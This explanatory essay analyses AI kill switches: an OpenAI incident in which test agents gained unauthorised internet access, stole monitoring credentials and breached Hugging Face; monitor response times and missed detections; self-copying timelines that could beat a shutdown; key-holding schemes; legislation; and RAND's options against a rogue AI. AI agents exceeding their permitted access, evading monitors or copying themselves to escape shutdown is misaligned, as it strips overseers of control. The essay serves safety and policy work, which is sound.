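OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff correctly traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and let it continue. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents communicating with one another.

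The delay on 19 July mattered too. While staff investigated, agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. At 17:34, three minutes before staff stopped the first runs, agents solved one of the problems they had been set. Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had done. One had created an administrator account that afternoon, which staff deleted more than seven hours after they began the shutdown. Hugging Face had to replace credentials that the agents had found.

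In this case the reply about large sites was right, because the developer controlled the computers that ran the models and could stop them once it knew there was a reason to. The failure came earlier, in detecting the problem and deciding what to do about it.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

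Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must stop a test unless they have a reason to let it continue. Previously they needed a reason to stop it, and on 27 June they decided they didn't have one. OpenAI is also working on a dead-man's switch that would end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. That averages two or three a minute over the four or five days from 9 to 13 July. At the same rate, agents could take about 75 to 90 actions in half an hour, compared with 800 to 1,000 in the five and a half hours that staff took on 19 July. If notification also took its full 30 minutes, the agents would have an hour instead of the rule's half-hour.

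OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even a response that took the full hour would have come in time. But OpenAI reached this conclusion about an incident it had already studied in detail, and the next incident may be different.

The procedure does nothing about behaviour that the monitor misses, so the 30-minute countdown might never begin. Axios describes tests in which Anthropic's monitoring system had ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It never detected 20 of them, and it detected only 8 all ten times. These were specially designed attacks on a different company's system, so the figures don't predict how often OpenAI's monitor would fail.

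### Racing a copy

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They say some agents already seem able to move to almost any device. If a system can do this before people detect it and order a shutdown, they conclude, cutting the power is unlikely to work. The same limit applies to a switch in a chip. A shutdown can contain a system only if:

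detection + decision + delivery + stopping < time to make a working copy elsewhere

The trillion-weight model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A 30-minute rule would be too slow if the alert came when the copying began, and so would a court order to disconnect a data centre. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) warns that such an order could give an agent time to copy itself. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a chip that needs a new permission every minute. Even that would be quick enough only if the authority decided to withhold permission within about 12 minutes. The real deadline would be somewhat later, because the system would also need suitable machines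 at the other end and time to get the copy running.

Developers could gain more time by limiting the total rate at which data leaves the data centre, because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At about four bytes per token, a limit of one megabyte per second would still let out 250,000 tokens of text each second, but copying a terabyte of weights would take about eleven and a half days. A circuit could enforce this limit by counting bytes.

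Eleven and a half days might still be too short. If an agent had started copying a model of this size at that speed when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, it would have finished at about 13:53 on 19 July, nearly two hours after the alert but almost four hours before staff began stopping the tests. A limit ten times lower would make the copying take almost four months and still let out 25,000 tokens a second.

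## Who should hold the switch?

A limit on outgoing data would give people more time to stop a model, but somebody still has to give the order. A chip can check that an order carries a valid signature, but not whether the sender stole the key, misread the evidence or wants to put a competitor out of business. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches but haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified.

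Having the key to a kill switch is different from having the legal right to order its use. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the US Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The department didn't need a key to the chips, but it needed the company to comply. Someone who stole a key could use it without legal authority or the company's cooperation.

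### Four possible holders

A model's developer usually knows the most about it and can act fastest. OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. But a shutdown costs a developer money and delays its work, and OpenAI's staff had investigated an earlier warning from the same test and let the test continue.

A chip maker that held the key could shut off its chips at any developer that uses them, including one that refuses to stop its own model. But it can't see what its customers' models are doing, so it would have to act on somebody else's evidence, perhaps against one of its largest customers.

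A government can overrule an unwilling company, and courts and voters can hold the government to account. But it would probably learn of a problem later than the developer, and its key to the switch would attract foreign spies.

The fourth option is to require several parties, such as a developer, a regulator and a judge, to agree before anyone can use the switch. This would prevent a thief or a corrupt official from using it alone, but it could also delay an honest official who needs to act quickly.

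| Holder | If someone steals the key | If the holder misuses it | If the holder won't stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The thief controls that developer's chips | It cuts off a customer during a business dispute | The model keeps earning money and doing harm |
| Chip maker | The thief controls every customer's chips | It halts chips to prevent resale or unofficial repairs | Only a government or the developer can step in |
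| Government | A foreign state may control the country's computing | Officials halt a critic's or an opponent's systems | Companies may assume that the model is safe |
| Several parties | One stolen key is not enough | Misuse requires a conspiracy | A few holders may be able to block everyone else |

The effect of losing a key depends on the device. If the holder loses the only key to a trigger, the chips keep running and nobody can send them a stop order. Losing the only key that signs licences has the opposite effect, because the chips stop when their licences run out. Backup copies reduce both risks, but each extra copy makes theft more likely. Having several holders protects against a lost key only if the chip needs fewer signatures than there are holders. Otherwise, losing one key has the same effect as losing them all.

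### How sure does the holder need to be?

Suppose a wrongful shutdown would cost $100 million and failing to stop a dangerous model would cost $9.9 billion. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping the model is better on average when:

p × 9,900 > (1 − p) × 100

This is true whenever p is above 1 per cent. But a holder who bears only some of the costs has reason to use a different threshold. A developer that would lose the whole $100 million in a shutdown, but would pay for only $900 million of the harm, would do better to wait until the danger was 10 per cent likely. An official who would be blamed for all of the harm, but for only a tenth of the cost of a shutdown, would act at about 0.1 per cent, where 999 out of 1,000 shutdowns would be false alarms.

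These figures are invented, and a developer that cares about its reputation might be more cautious than they suggest. They still show why neither party is an ideal judge. One compromise is to have the developer operate the switch and give a government the right to order its use, subject to court review. The main American bill on kill switches takes this approach.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

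The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only large commercial systems. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company with a powerful model and few customers would be exempt at first, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

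Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop running the model for users
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The term includes sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, even if nobody gets hurt, and the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The text doesn't specify who must commit the sabotage, so it might cover an employee who disabled the switch as well as a model that did.

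The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. A strong suspicion that an incident was about to happen would not be enough. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify.

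The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. The higher fine would be almost 15 times the daily revenue from a system that earned $500 million a year. But a system that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in over $20 million a day, so its owner might lose more by stopping it than by paying the fine. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

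The bill has an exception for a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a bug might pay nothing if it fixed the bug in that time.

The bill requires a capability but does not say that it must be in hardware, so a company could comply with ordinary software on its own servers. The duties fall on companies that operate AI systems, not on those that only make chips. The government would not receive a key and would depend on the company to carry out the order, so the bill would do little if the company had lost control of its computers.

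Lieu's bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even though his office presents it as a response to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents exclude structured testing, and that the breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that it stopped being a test once the agents reached the internet. The bill defines "red-teaming", one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define the other kinds.

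In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the term ended in January. If Congress didn't, someone would have to reintroduce it.

### Proposals elsewhere

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced systems sold in the United States. Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*).

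In September 2026 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request. He argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The objection did not defeat the bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Associated Press had already found senators in both parties who expected no progress on AI legislation.

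Digital Journal's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic told the BBC that kill switches might have to be mandatory.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Another proposal would place independent outsiders inside AI companies to verify their safety work (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). They might notice a problem earlier than a government department could. On 18 November, Newsom released wide-ranging recommendations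 and promoted a kill switch for dangerous models (LAist, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The quotation in the title refers to systems built in the United States. Any national switch would have limited reach over foreign systems, since Britain could stop chips on its own territory but not a model in an American data centre.

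### Nvidia's case against built-in switches

Nvidia, which would have to build many of these switches, opposes them. In an August 2025 post, it argued that putting a kill switch in a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who took over the switch could disable every machine that depended on it. Nvidia holds that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and that a remote off switch would create such a weakness.

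Nvidia also objects that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison some people had made to phones that owners can find or erase remotely, because those are optional software features that the user controls. Nvidia prefers monitoring and repair software that customers know about and agree to.

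The post also says that switches would damage trust in American technology. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. Nvidia sees a law requiring companies to add a weakness as the reverse of that policy.

Nvidia's claim that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor addresses a proposal that few engineers are making. Buyers would know about Petrie's licensing circuits, and outside experts could inspect the design. Nvidia has also restricted its own customers' chips when it had a commercial reason, as it did with the cryptocurrency limiter it announced in 2021. The objection about stolen keys is much stronger, because publishing a design does not protect its keys.

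### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls that the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it so that police with legal authority could listen to calls. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government would split between two agencies, and the police would need both parts.

The method of splitting the key was sound. To split the four-bit key 1011, for example, someone could choose four random bits, such as 0110, as the first part. The second part has a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ, which gives 1101. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers the key, but either part alone is useless because it is compatible with every possible four-bit key.

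At the start of each call, the Clipper chip sent a block of data that would let the police identify the chip and recover the key to the call. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make encrypted calls that the police could not read.

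Few people wanted to buy a telephone when the government held its encryption keys, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. The encryption method was classified, so independent experts could not examine it freely. The government abandoned the plan within a few years.

Clipper is a weaker precedent for Nvidia's warning about hackers than the post suggests. Blaze's method let users escape the government's control, but it did not let strangers listen to their calls. The closest equivalent for AI chips would be an owner finding a way to keep them running without permission. A thief with a stolen Clipper key could also have listened unnoticed, whereas people would soon notice if someone used a stolen stop key.

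Clipper is a better precedent for Nvidia's point about trust. It failed in the market mainly because people objected to who held the keys, and better engineering would not have changed that.

### China questions Nvidia

Nvidia had reason to reassure foreign customers. On 31 July 2025, a few days before the post appeared, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected security risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to meet American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch, and Nvidia denied that it did.

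An American law that put a switch in every exported chip would cause more trouble than suspicion alone. The United States could decide whether foreign buyers' computers could run. Some buyers would choose chips from elsewhere, so the switch would cover fewer of the world's AI systems.

Giving China a share of the key would not easily solve the problem. If a chip needed signatures from both countries to run, each could stop the other's chips. Two rivals might accept that as part of a treaty, because both would be equally exposed, but they would have little reason to accept it from a chip supplier. Letting each country license its own chips alone would leave neither able to stop the other's.

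### Can designers avoid a single point of failure?

Designers can reduce the danger by spreading control among several holders. Each holder would have a separate private key, and the chip would count the valid signatures on a message. The flexHEG design described earlier would use this method for changes to its firmware.

Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing a key to a thief, and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable when the others need a signature. If these events are independent, the risks are:

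| Signatures needed | Chance per year that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 of 7 | about 1 in 130 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 5 of 7 | about 1 in 15 million | about 1 in 270 |

Requiring two key holders to both approve protects against the theft of one key but makes delays more likely. Requiring any five of seven holders reduces the risk of both theft and delay compared with a single holder. However, a single problem could still affect all seven. For example, a flaw in shared signing equipment could expose every key, or an AI system that advised all the holders could mislead them all.

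If five of seven holders must sign, any three can block the other four. If the signatures trigger a shutdown, three holders could keep a dangerous model running. If the signatures license chips to keep running, three holders could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Designers could set different numbers for different decisions, such as two holders to slow a chip down and five to stop it completely.

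Petrie suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from each theft. Suppose a million chips share one key, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing it in a given year. With 100 keys for 10,000 chips each, and the same risk for every key, thieves would have a 63 per cent chance of stealing at least one. On average, 1 per cent of the chips would still be affected each year, but losing control of all million at once would be practically impossible unless the authority kept all 100 keys in the same vault.

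Batches could also make abuse easier to hide, because halting one unpopular company's batch might look like a technical fault, whereas halting every accelerator in a country would cause an uproar.

Long licences would protect users from network failures and give them time to contest a refusal. Under H.R. 9917, a company could take two days to ask for reconsideration of an order, and the department could take five more to answer. If a future law enforced such orders by refusing licences, a chip with eight days left on its licence would still be running when the answer came, but a dangerous model could also keep running for those eight days. Long licences would not help against a stolen trigger key, because a trigger takes effect at once.

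In theory, these measures address much of Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure, but not its objection about trust, because the chip's owner would still need other people's permission to use it, however carefully those people guarded their keys.

### The cost of stopping the wrong system

A wrongful shutdown would affect people who had nothing to do with the suspected danger. A hospital might use a model to decide which scans doctors should read first, and an electricity company might use the same model to plan repairs. Nvidia lists CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the equipment that contains its GPUs. A rule covering only data-centre accelerators would spare a GPU inside a scanner, but it could still interrupt work at a hospital that sends its images to a model in the cloud.

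On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. Likewise, an authority that stopped the wrong chips might not be able to restore everything at once by cancelling the order, especially if each chip needed a new licence and each interrupted job had to start again.

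H.R. 9917 requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It also suggests moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the action the Secretary takes in an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The text doesn't mention harm to users or provide compensation for a mistaken order.

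Hardware switches would make backups harder to arrange. A company that blocks one model in software can run an older one on the same chips within minutes. If an authority stops the chips, the older model has to run on other chips, and a hospital that relies on it would have to reserve them before an emergency.

### The power of a working switch

The holder of a kill switch can gain from it without using it. A government could warn a company that its licences might not be renewed unless it handed over customers' data or stopped working for a political opponent. A chip maker could demand higher fees. Such threats would become more effective as more businesses and public services came to depend on AI. They would also be hard to prove, because the chips would keep running and there would be no stop order for a court to examine.

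Making the switch more reliable or extending it to more chips would make it more useful both in an emergency and to someone who wanted to abuse it, so engineers can't solve the problem of abuse with either improvement.

Public records would help outsiders check the stop orders that a holder issues. A chip could reject any order without proof that it had been entered in a public log, although this would add a step that could fail in an emergency. H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to send Congress a report on each order and the reasons for it. But it would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might struggle to judge whether an order was justified. The bill also sets no expiry date for emergency orders.

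## If the switch fails, have humans lost control?

Suppose the holder of a kill switch gives a justified order to stop an AI system, and the system keeps running. The conclusion that humans have lost control for good depends on five premises:

1. The system is acting against human commands.
2. The switch was the last safeguard still working.
3. The switch fails when people use it.
4. Nothing else can stop the system.
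5. People can't undo the harm.

The argument needs all five. If any of them is false, people still have some control or can get it back.

| If this is false | Then |
|---|---|
| The system is acting against human commands | Somebody is directing it, or it has simply broken down |
| The switch was the last safeguard still working | Another safeguard, such as a limit on outgoing data, still confines the system while it runs |
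| The switch fails when people use it | The system stops |
| Nothing else can stop the system | People stop it later, probably at a higher cost |
| People can't undo the harm | People lose control for a time and then recover |

Under the definition from Somani and colleagues, a loss of control could begin before anyone tries the switch and end an hour later, so it need not be "for good". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence as "Deviation", "Bounded" or "Strict". The five premises together describe a case at the strict end.

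Even the first premise can be hard to establish in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns because, in the latter two, the system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that mistook a rogue system for a foreign weapon might retaliate against a country that was not involved.

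### What a failed switch reveals

An ability that lets a system defeat its switch may also let it defeat the other safeguards. How worried people should be depends on why the switch failed. In an earlier example, there was a 5 per cent chance that an opponent knew a way round the switch, and random faults would otherwise make it fail 0.05 per cent of the time. If that switch fails, the probability that the opponent got round it is:

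0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0005) ≈ 99 per cent

If random faults made the switch fail 10 per cent of the time, the probability would be much lower:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34 per cent

The failure of a well-maintained switch is therefore worse news than the failure of a neglected one, which could easily have broken by itself.

Whether humans keep control also depends on how the system defeated the switch. A system that forged a licence might also forge a firmware update, since both depend on signatures. A system that talked one official out of acting might persuade the next one too. But neither ability would let it refill a generator's fuel tank or reconnect an unplugged cable.

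People may discover the failure only in the emergency, when they have no time to build anything better. The attempt could also warn the system. Until then, a system that had been hiding its disobedience might not have known that anyone suspected it. Suppose responders have three independent ways to stop a system, each with a 50 per cent chance of working if the system isn't expecting it and a 20 per cent chance if it is. If they use all three at once, the chance that at least one works is:

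1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5 per cent

If they try them one at a time, and the first failure puts the system on its guard, the chance is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 68 per cent

Using everything at once would do much more damage if the alarm were false, so responders would have to weigh that damage against the surprise they would lose by holding something back.

A very capable system might learn little from a failed attempt to switch it off. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom says a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would presumably expect people to try this and would prepare if it didn't want that to happen. Surprise is therefore more useful against a system that can hide its intentions but can't yet predict what people will do.

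### Bostrom on limits and goals

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) divides methods of controlling an AI into two groups. Capability control, which includes kill switches, limits what the system can do, for example by confining it or shutting it down. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that would make it behave well even without those limits.

Bostrom calls devices that shut down a system automatically when they detect danger "tripwires". They can monitor three things:

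- **Behaviour:** detectors could look for attempts to escape. One of his examples is a fake internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch, an ancestor of Conitzer's web page that shuts down any system that visits it.
- **Ability:** frequent tests could slow or pause a system that was improving unexpectedly fast.
- **Internal processes:** a monitor could look for changes in the system's goals, or for the moment when it first forms a plan to deceive people.

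He considers tripwires an important addition to other safeguards during development. He doubts that they could hold a fully developed superintelligence, because people couldn't be confident that it had no way around a device designed by humans. In the interview with Oxford University Press, he asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off switch on the back of the neck.

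Weak limits can still be useful. Bostrom thinks that even a fairly insecure method may be worth having if people can easily add it to others, and that a strong method may be a bad choice if it rules out other good safeguards. But limits supplement good goals and can't replace them. According to a summary of his book from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, people would have to put either kind of method in place before a system became superintelligent, because doing so afterwards might be impossible.

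If an AI system has the right goals, a broken switch is a fault that somebody should repair, and the system might even report it. If it has the wrong goals, a working switch gives people time to correct them, but only while the system can't defeat it. Bostrom's doubts are about superintelligence, so they count less against using a switch on a system that its operators can still outwit.

### What the system would still need

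A system that has got around its switch still needs electricity, cooling and working chips, which people currently provide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, suggests that to be capable of threatening humanity's existence, an AI might need the ability to survive without human maintainers and influence over both computer systems and the physical world.

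Refusing repairs would work slowly. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least 13 accelerators to hold it, so a pair of servers with 16 could lose three and continue. If 5 per cent of the working accelerators failed each year, and nobody replaced them, the model would have about an even chance of still fitting on the rest after five years. (The failure rate is invented, and other parts of the servers could fail first.)

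Refusing to deliver fuel would work sooner. Data centres in Virginia ran on backup power for several days after the 2025 substation fire, but diesel generators need fuel deliveries to run for much longer. To stop the deliveries, people would have to know which building to cut off and agree to do it. A rogue system might pay its bills through ordinary business accounts, so the drivers and technicians who kept it running would not know they were supporting it. If hospitals and businesses relied on the same system, some people would have good reasons to oppose a shutdown.

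A switch may also fail only partly. If a stop order goes to 1,000 servers and 900 stop, the system keeps running with a tenth of its former computing power. That would hamper a large attack much more than a small one.

### RAND's last options

Vermeer studied possible responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He chose three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, with global effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his findings don't apply to a system that people can still contain.

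The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the field tenfold, reducing the induced voltage to about 50 volts. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to have significant shielding, so the pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips.

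One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take:

150 million × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The explosions would have to be spaced out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war and strike back. The pulses would also cripple the electricity and communications that people needed to fight the AI, and the AI might survive on shielded machines or restore itself from backups. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable.

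Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from copying itself further and prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routes:** the networks that form the internet's backbone could all stop advertising routes through their systems. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States.
- **Names:** the domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If they all shut down, stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
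- **Cables:** disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

The second method may be the most practical, but a capable AI could easily get round it. All three methods would seriously harm people, who use the internet to run financial systems, emergency services and industrial equipment. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

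The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system's copies and delete them. The hunters could have entire data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But the restrictions needed to keep the hunters under human control might also make them too weak to win. Digital vermin would ideally have their own kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to remove them itself.

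Vermeer considers these tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options. He concludes that existing technical measures may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends that governments plan with partners before a crisis, so that many countries can act locally and at once. He also stresses preventing such a crisis. The study is preliminary, but it gives real support to the premise that nothing else could stop the system, at least once it has spread.

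### Taking more risks because there is a switch

A switch can also make an emergency more likely if people take greater risks because they trust it. Suppose operators run 10,000 AI systems for a year. Without a switch, ten systems cause emergencies, and every emergency becomes a disaster. The table shows what happens if the operators add a switch that fails one time in ten.

| What the operators do | Emergencies | Disasters |
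|---|---|---|
| Run the systems without a switch | 10 | 10 |
| Add the switch and run the same systems | 10 | 1 |
| Add the switch and run systems ten times as likely to need it | 100 | 10 |
| Believe the switch fails one time in 100, and run systems 100 times as likely to need it | 1,000 | 100 |

When the systems are ten times as likely to need the switch, the operators have ten times as many emergencies and the same number of disasters as they started with. In the last row, they still expect ten disasters but get 100, because they have overestimated how well the switch works.

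Psychologists and economists call this behaviour risk compensation, and they disagree about how common it is. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied American car safety standards and concluded that they had no overall effect. He reasoned that drivers would exchange some of the extra safety for "driving intensity". According to *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), an article about HIV prevention, later research showed that his results were wrong.

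*Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* (2019) cites an American government figure that puts the reduction in the risk of death from seat belts at 45 per cent. If belts cut the risk of dying in a given crash by that much, drivers would need to have about 80 per cent more such crashes to cancel the benefit:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8

Research on cycle helmets is more divided. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye-tracking device mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests, even though these involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. This suggests that merely wearing safety equipment can make people bolder, but the result may not apply to cycling on busy roads.

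Other studies have found little sign of compensation on the road. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) describes an analysis that found almost the same protective effect after adjusting for possible compensation. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013) re-examined Walker's claim that drivers pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets and did not support it, though all the data came from one cyclist, Walker himself.

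*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews further studies with mixed results. One found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, another that men but not women rode faster with a helmet, and a third that motorcyclists who wore helmets tended to ride faster. These results suggest that some people compensate for protection by taking more risks in some situations, but they give little reason to expect the added risk to cancel the whole benefit of a safety device.

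None of these studies covered AI developers, who might compensate more. A cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet risks his own safety, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on people outside the company. Road accidents are also common enough to show how well a helmet or seat belt works. A developer might go for years without learning how often its kill switch would fail, and competition would give it a reason to assume the switch is reliable.

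Some extra risk may be worth taking. A reliable switch could let people use a valuable system that would be too dangerous without one, much as good brakes let people drive at a useful speed. But it is dangerous to count the same protection twice, for example by testing less because there is a switch and then also relying on the switch to cover anything the tests missed. Regulators could ask developers to show that a system is safe enough to run before taking the switch into account.

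### Three ways for a switch to fail

If a switch fails in a test, people haven't lost control, because the system wasn't resisting and they can stop it another way. But the failure shows that they had less protection than they thought. Apollo Research, which published the *Playbook*, warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. Many chips with the same undiscovered fault could contribute to that state. Until someone repairs the fault, operators should treat every chip of that design as if it had no switch.

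A failed test improves safety only if people act on it. Bostrom makes a similar point about tripwires. Even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if an impatient team simply switches the system back on, or changes it just enough to avoid setting off the tripwire again.

If the switch fails in a real emergency but the system can't quickly set itself up elsewhere, people have lost control for the moment and can probably regain it. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful in this kind of case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. If the companies involved refused to act, a court order would be the most realistic way to stop the system. But if the system was breaking into ten organisations a day and the order took five days, it would break into 50 more in that time, and some of the harm might be permanent even if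 people regained control.

If the system can spread, the outcome depends on whether people can remove copies faster than the system makes them. Suppose there are 100 copies, and the number doubles each day before responders remove some. If they remove 60 per cent each day, 80 copies are left after one day and about 11 after ten. If they remove 40 per cent, there are 120 after one day and about 620 after ten. Kill switches on other machines could help responders remove copies faster, provided the first switch failed because of a local fault and not a mistake in a design they all share.
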